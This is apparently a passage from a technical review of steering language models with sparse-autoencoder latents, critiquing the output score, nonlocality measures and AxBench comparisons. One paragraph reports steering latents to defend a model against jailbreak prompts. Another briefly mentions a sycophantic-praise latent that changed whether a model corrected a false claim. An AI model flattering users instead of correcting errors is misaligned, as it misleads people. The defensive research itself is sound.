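The hybrids behave like the "primary" latent. Steering with the "contact" latent makes the model write about lenses, as if the word "contact" had just appeared in the text. But "lenses" is among that latent's top 20 tokens, so it counts towards the output score. "School" is presumably not among the top 20 tokens for the "primary" latent, or that latent would have scored much higher.

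Pairs like "contact lenses" and "long term" are collocations, words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Arad and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is zero when two tokens occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. They compared each latent's top logit-lens token with the tokens that steering produced. For latents with a high output score and a low input score, the average was negative. This is what successful steering should look like, because the model writes the top token itself, and a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text. Latents with high input scores had clearly higher PMI, whatever their output score. These averages rest on only 100 to 200 pairs per model, because the published PMI values that Arad and colleagues used cover few pairs.

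A high output score is therefore not quite enough to justify choosing a latent for steering. A user who amplifies "contact" hoping for text about getting in touch will get text about lenses, and the high input score is a warning sign of this.

### What the two scores miss

Both scores depend on the logit lens. The output score measures whether steering promotes the tokens that the logit lens lists, not how much steering changes the output. The "primary" latent reliably makes the model write "school", yet its output score is almost zero because the logit lens lists the wrong tokens for it. With a different list, perhaps from TokenChange, it might count as an output-side latent for "school".

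The output score is also based on only one token. A latent that gives each of its 20 tokens a probability of 4% would put 80% of the model's output probability on those tokens but still score about 0.04.

A more serious limitation is that a short list of tokens cannot capture the effects of some latents. Templeton and colleagues' addition latent made Claude 3 Sonnet answer 3 instead of 2 when the code called for multiplication. The tokens it promotes depend on the numbers in the prompt, and the neutral prompt "In my experience," contains no numbers. The sycophantic-praise latent changed whether the model corrected a false claim, and Danilov and colleagues' assistant latents changed the character that the model adopted, sometimes several turns into a conversation. One token after a neutral prompt would reveal little about any of these effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar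 limit to their descriptions, which can express only what the model's vocabulary can.

Templeton and colleagues found their latents in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If Claude resembles Gemma 2, this is close to the region where both scores are low. Nobody outside Anthropic can score Claude's latents, but the comparison suggests that a latent can score low on both measures and still have an effect. Arad and colleagues suggest that such latents play intermediate roles. They wanted to find latents that steer towards a concept with identifiable words, so it matters little for their purpose if the filter also rejects some latents with other effects.

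### Effects that change with the context

The output score also assumes that a latent's effect after one neutral prompt is a good guide to its effect elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues tested this in their ablation experiments at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which covered three types of SAE. With $\Delta^{(c)}$ for the change in the logits when they remove a latent in context $c$, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

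$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\big(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)}\big)$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated. When $C$ is low, further tests check for other patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on what a latent does. A latent for Paris carries the same information wherever it is active, so they call it value-like. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word performs the same operation on different words each time, so they call it pointer-like. In programming, a pointer is a variable that stores the location of a value. The model must raise the logit for "apple" to copy "apple" and the logit for "car" to copy "car", so even a latent essential to copying need not have the same direction of effect every time.

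The search for pointer-like latents used four tasks in which the prompt supplies a pattern or rule. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, pick the label that the prompt assigned to certain words, apply rules about made-up categories, or translate words after a few examples. The search kept the latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly, with similar requirements within each family of prompts.

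These latents affect the model's accuracy. In the labelling task, removing nine latents of one SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than removing the matched controls, although in one case it fell by only 4.3 points.

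Yet of the 239 latents selected across tasks and SAEs, only three shifted the logits in a consistent direction, and three more affected just a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fit no category.

The selection method makes this result less surprising. A latent had to be active across prompts with many different answers, so one that promotes a particular word was very unlikely to qualify.

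The value-like latents are a fairer test. Hoang and colleagues chose them with a procedure meant to find latents whose values can be swapped between prompts to change which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had a consistent direction, or about one in 400. Effects within a few dimensions were more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the type of SAE. But this group may include unrelated latents too. For one SAE, the procedure selected 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the total, and it seems unlikely that so many specifically concern countries.

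Another limitation is that the study used layer 12, which is just short of halfway through this model, where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero. The study cannot show whether effects vary as much in the late layers, where most output-side latents are. The effects of a latent like the one for "hair" could well be more consistent, because it has fewer layers after it to make its effects depend on context.

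### Nonlocality as a measure of abstractness

A low input score is also ambiguous, because the latent may respond to something abstract that has no typical word or to nothing recognisable. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) try to measure abstractness without labels or the logit lens. Their idea is that a latent for a particular word depends on one or two tokens, while a latent for an abstract property depends on evidence spread over a long passage.

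Suppose latent $a$ is active at position $T$ with activation $z_a(T)$. The influence of an earlier position $t$ is the squared length of the gradient of that activation with respect to the token embedding $x_t$. Dividing by the total turns the influences into shares that sum to one, and the nonlocality is the entropy of those shares:

$$J_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a(T)}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{t'} J_{t'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

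Lin and colleagues average $H$ over the passages that activate the latent most strongly. $H$ is 0 if a single token has all the influence and 5 bits if 32 tokens share it equally. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the name "Robert" has an $H$ near 0. A latent for words that introduce relative clauses has an $H$ of 3.2 bits, equivalent to about nine equally influential tokens, and one for expressions of uncertainty has an $H$ of 5.0 bits.

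Two tests support interpreting nonlocality as a rough measure of abstractness. Lin and colleagues inserted latents' usual trigger words into unrelated passages, and latents with high nonlocality were less likely to respond (correlations of −0.39 to −0.46). When they paraphrased passages that activated the latents, activations persisted somewhat better in latents with high nonlocality, though this correlation was only 0.27.

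Average nonlocality rises through the first half of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and levels off around layers 13 to 16. This may explain why input scores fall towards the middle. If a latent's activation depends on thirty tokens, the token where it is most active may not be typical of what the latent detects. But nonlocality stays level through the late layers, where output scores are high, so it cannot distinguish a middle-layer latent with no obvious output from a late one that promotes a word.

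Nonlocality also does not reliably predict how well steering works. When Lin and colleagues clamped the 20% of latents with the highest nonlocality in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1%. But clamping the 20% with the lowest nonlocality gave 90.3%, and clamping a random 20% gave 90.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on nonlocality. In two other models, steering with either the high or the low group lowered accuracy.

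A latent that responds to something trivial can still have a large effect on a complex behaviour. Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that an earlier method had selected to defend the same model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Twenty-one of them had a nonlocality of zero, because they were active almost only on the first token of the text. Steering with these 21 raised the share of disguised requests that the model handled safely from 51% to 91%, compared with 63% for a random direction of the same strength. With the four latents that responded to the content of the request, the share was 50%.

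## The AxBench comparison and the effect of filtering by output score

A latent gets a high output score if amplifying it after one neutral prompt makes the model likely to write a word that the logit lens lists for that latent. To steer a chatbot usefully, more is needed, because the model also has to bring up the right concept, follow the user's request and write readable text. AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, rates all three together, and SAEs did badly on it. Arad and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of latents. They report that SAE steering scores double or triple when they exclude latents with low output scores, but much of that improvement has other causes.

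### How AxBench works

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope SAE latents. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, its main dataset has 500 concepts for layer 20 and 500 for layer 31. The SAE method steers towards a concept by amplifying the latent with that label.

The pairing helps SAEs in one way, because every concept has a latent by construction, while a user-written list would include some concepts that the SAE never learned. But the labels describe the text that activates a latent, so the benchmark tests whether amplifying a latent produces what the latent detects. The "primary" latent would probably score low, however reliably it makes the model write "school".

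For each concept, the model answers ten ordinary requests while being steered. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, the requests come from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of instructions for testing chatbots. Half of the ten serve to choose the steering factor, and the other half provide the score. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each reply and gives it three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- **Concept:** does the reply include the concept, and does it do so naturally?
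- **Instruction:** is the reply related to the request?
- **Fluency:** does the text read well?

In the wording that Arad and colleagues used for their own run, the judge's instruction rating measures only whether the reply is on the same topic as the request, regardless of coherence or informativeness. A reply to a maths problem could therefore get a 2 even if its answer is wrong.

The overall score is the harmonic mean that the Eiffel Tower experiment also used, here of the concept rating $c$, the instruction rating $i$ and the fluency rating $f$:

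$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

The choice of mean matters because a steering method can easily get two good ratings and still be useless. A method that does nothing leaves the model fluent and on topic, so an ordinary average would give it 1.33 out of 2, whereas the harmonic mean gives it 0. The harmonic mean also gives 0 to a method that pushes so hard that the model repeats the concept's name until the text ends.

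### The rivals and their scores

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with methods ranging from a written instruction to training on examples of each concept. The table gives the published scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, which goes before the user's request | 1.075 | 1.072 |
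| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the model's internal state on texts that contain the concept | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction per concept, for both detecting and promoting it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Trains small matrices that change the model's weights, on texts that contain the concept | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
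| SAE | Amplifies the latent that the concept's label belongs to | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Amplifies the latent whose activation best separates texts with the concept from texts without it | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting doesn't act at any layer. It has two scores because each layer has its own list of concepts.

Wu and colleagues concluded that prompting steers better than all existing methods, that finetuning comes second, and that SAEs "are not competitive". They concluded the same about SAEs in the benchmark's other half, which tests how well each method detects a concept in text.

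SAEs still steered better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept. The probes' directions scored only 0.108 and 0.099 on Wu and colleagues' leaderboard. Difference in means beat SAEs clearly at layer 20 but only narrowly at layer 31.

An automatic label may describe its latent badly, so SAE-A instead uses texts already sorted by concept to find the latent that best detects the concept. This made almost no difference to the scores. If the main problem had been that the labels misdescribed what the latents detect, SAE-A should have helped. The result fits the view that how well a latent detects a concept poorly predicts whether it will promote that concept.

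### A test on open-ended text

Before turning to AxBench, Arad and colleagues checked whether the output score predicts steering in free-running text. They steered with each latent while Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B continued 50 neutral openings, such as "Once upon a time," by up to 20 tokens. Their measure, generation success, is the average number of tokens in a continuation that appear on the latent's list of 20 logit-lens tokens:

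$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \big|\{t \in s : t \in \ell\}\big|$$

Here $S$ is the set of continuations and $\ell$ is the list.

A model that repeats one listed word 20 times would get a success score of 20, so the measure needs a limit. For each latent, they tried twelve steering factors from 0.2 to 20 and discarded any with a success score above 3. From the rest, they chose the factor with the highest ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text. Gibberish has high perplexity, which lowers the ratio.

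Without a filter, average success was about 0.5 to 0.6, or roughly one listed token in every two continuations. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Much of this gain was already present at a threshold of 0.01, which added about 0.4.

High output scores are mostly found in late layers, so filtering by output score might have helped only because it selected those layers. To check, the researchers repeated the test using only late layers (from layer 16 in the smaller model and layer 24 in the larger one). Average success was about 0.8 before filtering and again reached 1.1 to 1.4 afterward. Choosing late layers therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and filtering by output score improves success further.

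Randomly chosen subsets of the same size gave no significant gain. This result was almost certain, because a random subset has the same expected average as the full set, but the control does rule out the possibility that the improvement came by chance from averaging over fewer latents.

The larger problem is that the output score and generation success depend on the same list of tokens. The score measures whether a listed token becomes likely after "In my experience,", and generation success measures whether listed tokens appear after 50 openings, one of which is "In my experience,". The test shows that the effect carries over to other prompts and lasts for more than one token, but not that the text is about the concept a user had in mind.

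The method for choosing the steering factor also works against latents with low output scores. Arad and colleagues give three examples with an output score of 0, for "engineers", "machines" and "exposure". The chosen factor for each was 0.2, the weakest available, and the steered text showed no sign of the concept. If a latent never produces its listed tokens, the ratio gives no reason to choose a stronger factor, even if that factor would have had a clear effect on other words. For a "profile" latent with an output score of 0.73, the chosen factor was 4, and the model wrote a sensible sentence about profile pictures.

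### The gain on AxBench

Arad and colleagues then reran the SAE part of AxBench on the 1,000 pairs for Gemma-2-9B and averaged the scores of the latents that passed each threshold.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
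| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The claimed two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the last row with the first, where the score rose by a factor of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. But the second row, which involves no filtering, is already well above the first. Within the rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total increase was already present without filtering.

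Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they drew different instructions, or because a language model is an unstable judge. Their appendix contains two more specific possible explanations. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of a version of GPT-4o, and they matched the requests to the concept, for example by using school maths problems for mathematical concepts. They describe this matching as AxBench's own procedure, but Jørgensen and Hansen's account mentions only Alpaca-Eval. If the published scores came from unmatched requests, the rerun was easier, because a mathematical concept fits more naturally into a maths problem than into a request for a poem.

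Arad and colleagues also combine the ratings in a different order from AxBench. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each reply and then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test replies, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Their order never gives a lower result and often gives a higher one. Suppose one reply gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each reply has a harmonic mean of 0, so AxBench's order gives 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

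This particularly benefits a method whose replies sometimes ignore the request and sometimes leave out the concept. SAE steering is probably such a method, since the best strength for one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another. The different order could therefore explain a good part of the gap between the first two rows, but we would have to rescore the original replies to know how much.

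None of this affects comparisons within the rerun, so 1.9 and 1.2 are much better estimates of the filter's effect. Even the 1.9 is uncertain, though. At layer 20, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the average, so the latents removed in that step steered better on average than those that remained. The average then jumped from 0.338 to 0.546 at the last threshold. A reliable predictor of steering would more likely produce a steady rise, as at layer 31. At the 0.01 threshold, the gain over no filter was about 15% at layer 20 and 17% at layer 31.

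Jørgensen and Hansen's 2026 rebuttal of AxBench relies mainly on labelled data, but they also tested their method with and without an output-score threshold of 0.001. They call the resulting improvement "rather modest". This agrees with Arad and colleagues' results at the same threshold, where filtering raised the score by 27% at layer 20 and 7% at layer 31.

### Which method is the best one?

Arad and colleagues write that at layer 20 their filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance. They must be comparing with LoRA, because the filtered SAEs' score of 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602. But LoRA was only the fourth-best method at that layer. The filtered SAEs reach 87% of ReFT-r1's score, 70% of LoReFT's and 51% of prompting's.

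For layer 31, they claim the best result of any representation-based method, meaning one that works on the model's internal state. Their score of 0.470 beats ReFT-r1's 0.401 and is about three times the score for difference in means, but it is far below the 0.764 of LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning). The claim holds only if LoReFT counts as finetuning rather than as a representation-based method.

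Arad and colleagues wrote in the preprint that filtering makes SAEs "competitive with supervised methods". In the abstract of the version published at the conference EMNLP in November 2025, they described SAEs as "matching the performance of existing supervised methods". The preprint's weaker wording fits the results better. At layer 31, filtered SAEs matched or beat two of the four supervised methods in the table, but they reached only 81% of LoRA's score. All these percentages also compare scores obtained with different judges, different choices of requests and different orders of averaging.

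### The filter removes concepts

Every concept in AxBench has exactly one latent. The filter discards latents with low output scores without replacing them, so their concepts also drop out of the average. The filtered SAE score therefore covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and the other methods cover all 500.

Arad and colleagues don't say how many pairs remained, but their averages put a limit on it. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that pass the 0.1 threshold at layer 20. If the filtered average uses the same scores as the unfiltered one, the surviving pairs contribute $0.546\,q$ to the overall average of 0.293. No score can be negative, so

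$$0.546\,q \le 0.293, \qquad q \le 0.54$$

The filter must have removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and at least 18% at layer 31.

The true losses are probably much greater, particularly at layer 20, because the limit is reached only if every discarded latent scored 0. If the discarded latents averaged 0.25, only about 15% of the pairs would have remained. Layer 20 is also near the middle of this 42-layer model, where Arad and colleagues found that most latents have output scores near zero. A small number of remaining pairs would explain why the scores at layer 20 vary so erratically between thresholds.

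If a user needs to steer towards all 500 concepts, and each concept without a latent counts as 0, the filtered SAE's score is $0.546\,q$, which by the inequality is at most 0.293. Filtering can therefore show which concepts to drop, but it cannot by itself improve the result for a fixed list of concepts.

It's unclear whether the competing methods would do better or worse on the surviving concepts. A high output score requires a concept with recognisable words, and such concepts are probably easier for any method to introduce and for a judge to notice, in which case the competing methods' scores would rise too. Scoring every method on the same surviving concepts would settle this without new steering, since the benchmark already includes the competing methods' outputs for those concepts.

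Knowing which latents are unlikely to steer well is still useful. The output score needs no labelled examples, and computing it took about six seconds per latent on a single GPU. At that rate, scoring an SAE with 16,000 latents would take a little over a day, and a user browsing them could then see which are likely to produce the words they appear to stand for. Arad and colleagues also intend the score for choosing between several candidate latents for one concept, such as "apple". AxBench can't test that use because it has only one latent per concept. A proper test would gather all the latents whose labels fit a concept, steer with the one that has the highest output score, and keep every concept in the average.

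### What a steering score can settle

AxBench measures fairly directly how well a language model judge rates replies when a user amplifies one latent to get the concept on its label. For the latents that Wu and colleagues used, the ratings were usually not very good. Filtering by output score raises the average for the latents that remain, but they still perform well below prompting.

Even as a practical measure, the score depends heavily on the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies on or near the right topic that still got a concept rating of 0. Because the score is a harmonic mean, each such mistake makes the whole reply's score 0. They also ran a small trial in which Danish undergraduates rated texts. The students tended to be somewhat more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some of the ratings. There was no clear sign that the model favoured one steering method over another, but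 the trial was too small to rule this out.

AxBench can't show whether latents are the variables that the model computes with. A good score is weak evidence for this, because a method can steer well without finding anything the model already used. ReFT-r1's directions were trained partly for their effect on the output. LoRA changes the weights themselves, so its score doesn't show that the unmodified model was using LoRA's matrices.

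A bad score is just as ambiguous. Claude 3 Sonnet's addition latent changed the result of a calculation, but a judge looking for the concept of addition in replies to unrelated requests might well find nothing. To test whether a model computes with a latent, a researcher has to intervene during a task where the latent should matter and check whether the answer changes in the specific way its supposed role implies.

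### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline. Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions, and the prompting method instructs it to include a concept. Amplifying a latent puts the model in a state its training did not prepare it for. They also call steering with latents a form of controlled damage.

They also concede that the comparison matters for most practical applications. A company that wants its chatbot to mention baseball doesn't care whether instruction training gave prompting an advantage. That training is part of the model the company is using, and a method that doesn't make use of it needs some other advantage. The reply to the objection seems right on this point. The objection is stronger when someone cites prompting's lead as evidence that SAEs have failed to find meaningful directions, because a model's ability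 to follow an instruction doesn't show how it represents the concept in the instruction.

In the published scores, LoRA, LoReFT, ReFT-r1 and difference in means also beat the SAE at both layers, and none of them relies on telling the model what to write. They do have another advantage, because each learns from example texts for every concept. Arad and colleagues count it in favour of SAEs that they need no such examples. But according to Wu and colleagues, a language model can generate the examples for less than one cent per concept, so the saving is trivial for a short list of concepts. Not needing examples would matter more to someone exploring a model without knowing in advance which concepts to look for.

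AxBench also tests steering under conditions that should suit prompting best, since every target is a concept described briefly in words and the task is always to add that concept to the output. Amplifying a latent could be more useful when a user can't put the target into words or when the model might ignore the instruction, but AxBench's main scores don't cover those cases.

Two later methods each outscore prompting in at least one setting on the undated AxBench leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce steering vectors, scores 1.091 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. RePS, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, scores 0.756 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.698 for prompting, but prompting scores higher than RePS in the other three settings. The leaderboard is for rank-1 methods,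 which steer along a single direction at a time, as amplifying one latent does, so this limit does not explain why SAEs score lower. The more likely causes are that SAE training chooses directions for reconstruction and that AxBench picks among them by labels that describe what the latents detect.

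## Other ways to find or build latents that steer

If SAEs steer badly because of how researchers train them and choose among their latents, changing either should help. Researchers have tried choosing latents with a new measure, using labels from human-tagged text, combining latents, and training SAEs in ways that account for later layers. They report gains from nearly all of these methods, though some of the gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest.

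### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and reconstructed the residual stream at a middle layer. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token.

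To measure interpretability, a language model read 15 short passages that activate a latent and wrote a description of it. The model then guessed which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 were random passages, so even with a useless description, a model could usually score about 71% by always answering "none". Each SAE's score is the average over 100 random latents.

To test steering, Wang and colleagues amplified the same 100 latents and scored the replies with AxBench's three ratings, using the latents' descriptions as target concepts. Some descriptions, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", are so vague that a judge could hardly recognise the concept in a reply.

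They compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's $\tau$. Leaving ties aside, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where a pair of SAEs agrees if the more interpretable one also steers better. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the more interpretable SAE was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

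The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among those with about 520 active latents it was −0.22, but each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be chance. When Jørgensen and Hansen later steered with SAEs of high and low sparsity, sparsity seemed to matter little.

These correlations compare averages over whole SAEs. They don't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE, which is what a user choosing a latent would want to know.

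### Token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the correlation was weak because many latents can't steer at all. To find those that can, they measured how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. For next-token probabilities $p$, let $\mathcal{I}_k$ be the $k$ most likely tokens. Token confidence is

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

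A lower $C_k$ means that the model is more confident, despite the name. In the paper's preprint, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang and colleagues set $k$ to 1, used a steering factor of 10 and measured the change in $C_1$ after the neutral prompt "From my experience,". With $k = 1$, only the probability of the top token matters. If steering raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C_1$ is $\log(0.2/0.8)$, about −1.4. Wang and colleagues prefer latents that produce a large change in either direction.

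Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, this measure doesn't use the logit lens, so it doesn't depend on which token becomes more likely. It could pick out the "primary" latent, which the output score misses, because that latent makes the model confident about "school". But it would not reveal that the latent's label is wrong. It can also miss a large effect, because a latent that replaces one top token with another of the same probability gets a $\Delta C_1$ of zero.

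The preprint gives these average steering scores, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, but the scores in the table are only 41%, 37% and 13% higher, an average of 30%. We get a figure close to 52.52% only if we divide the difference by the score for all latents instead of the score for latents chosen by output score.

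The selection procedure may have inflated even the 30%. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by token confidence, formed several subsets from the extremes of the ranking, some with only one to five latents, and kept the subset that steered best. The best of several small subsets will usually beat the overall average even if the ranking is random, so repeating the procedure with a random ranking would have been a useful control. The output-score selection used subsets of the same size, but if that size was the best one for token confidence, the comparison still favours token confidence.

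After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. In the preprint it was −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But that is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, which is a misleading measure because an SAE with a low starting score can double it easily. The more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, so their percentage gains would tend to be smaller even if they still steered better after selection. In the published version, Wang and colleagues use the steering score after selection instead, and again find a correlation of about zero.

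They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer best. The preprint's analysis can't support this, because its interpretability score is an average over 100 random latents of the SAE, while the gain comes from a selected few. Those few could be unusually easy or hard to describe without changing the average much.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen kept existing SAEs but replaced the labels that language models had written. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, through the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. For each post, they recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active, and counted the latent as predicting the tag if that share exceeded a threshold.

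To match latents with tags, they use a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a latent picks out most of the posts with a tag and few others. The ordinary F1 score depends on how common the tag is, so scores for rare and common tags are not comparable. The calibrated version estimates what the score would be if every tag had the same frequency $\pi_0$:

$$F_1^c = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

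Here $\pi$ is the tag's real frequency and $\tau$ is the threshold (not Kendall's coefficient). $TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent picks out, $FP$ is the number of untagged posts that it picks out, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts that it misses.

Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalizes false positives heavily. In an invented example where 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", each false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss. With a low threshold, a latent picks out 80 of the tagged posts and 20 others, for an ordinary F1 of 0.80 and a calibrated F1 of 0.42. With a high threshold, it picks out 50 tagged posts and one other, for an ordinary F1 of 0.66 and a calibrated F1 of 0.62. The calibrated score is higher with the high threshold, where a passing mention of baseball is not enough for the latent to pick out a post.

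Jørgensen and Hansen discard tags with too few posts (50 was a good minimum) and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of a latent and a tag. Each pair gets its own steering strength. Calibrating F1 may not be essential. Ordinary F1 did poorly in early trials but later seemed to work well, and they suspect this was because they raised the minimum number of posts from 20 to 50.

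The latents steered much better than those in AxBench. With the tags from several forums, they scored about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' results, though still below prompting. In one test, Jørgensen and Hansen amplified an "alcohol" latent and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. When they amplified a "China" latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 overall because the judge gave it 0 for following the instruction.

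The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts. Stack Exchange tags are simpler, and prompting scored better on them than on Neuronpedia's labels, as LoRA probably would. It is fairer to compare latents with prompting on the same tags. Prompting had a large lead in the concept rating with Neuronpedia labels, but the gap mostly closed with the tags. Most of prompting's remaining lead must therefore come from the ratings for fluency and following the instruction.

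The method also worked in settings that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for tuning. They tuned it on layer 32 with seven forums, and left out layer 17 and the forums for chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics. But they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the method.

### Better labels or better latents?

The output-score filter raised Jørgensen and Hansen's scores only modestly. Without it, their pipeline matches latents with tags purely by when the latents are active, and they call it surprising that latents chosen this way still have the effects the tags predict.

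This result is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' explanation that AxBench used many unsuitable latents. If the filter contributes so little, better labels and individually tuned strengths are the obvious explanations for much of the gain.

But the pipeline also selects better latents. Jørgensen and Hansen compared its latents with random ones, using Neuronpedia's labels for both. The pipeline's latents steered better, even without the output score, so new labels can't fully explain the improvement.

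AxBench's SAE-A method is another reason for doubt, because it also chose latents with labelled text but scored no better than using the original labels. But SAE-A needed a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and dropped all other tags. Part of their gain may therefore come from leaving out concepts for which the SAE has no good latent, as part of Arad and colleagues' gain does.

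It is also uncertain how much tuning contributes. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, a hundred random latents with Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as SAEs had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen don't specify whether the strength was also tuned individually for each of these latents. If it was, tuning alone achieves little.

An experiment could test these explanations separately. It would steer a fixed set of latents, half with high output scores and half with low ones, each at a common strength and at its own best strength. The same judge would rate every reply against both the latent's Neuronpedia label and a new label, and the average would include every latent. If Arad and colleagues are right, the latents with low output scores will do badly under both labels, but if the labels were the problem, many of these latents will do well under the new ones. Some of the new labels should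 be based on what the latents make the model write, because even an accurate label based on activating text would still be "primary" rather than "school" for the "primary" latent.

### Finding a better direction for one latent

Even when a latent is labeled correctly, its decoder direction may not be the best vector for producing its effect, because steering along it may also change other latents. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) proposed SAE-targeted steering, which looks for a better vector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) describes the method as using a linear approximation to reduce side effects.

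The approximation is a map from steering vectors to the latents that they change. In its simplest form, a researcher steers with many different vectors $v$, measures the resulting changes $y$ in all the latents' activations, and fits

$$y \approx Mv + b$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $M$ predicts how latent $i$ responds to a steering vector. Among vectors of a given length, the one parallel to that row should raise latent $i$ the most. The other rows predict how the other latents will respond, so a researcher can choose a vector that raises latent $i$ slightly less but disturbs the others less.

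Fitting the map takes many steered runs but no labelled text. Once the map is fitted, finding a vector for another latent takes only some linear algebra. Because the map is a linear approximation, it is likely to be less reliable for strong interventions.

### Combining neighbouring latents

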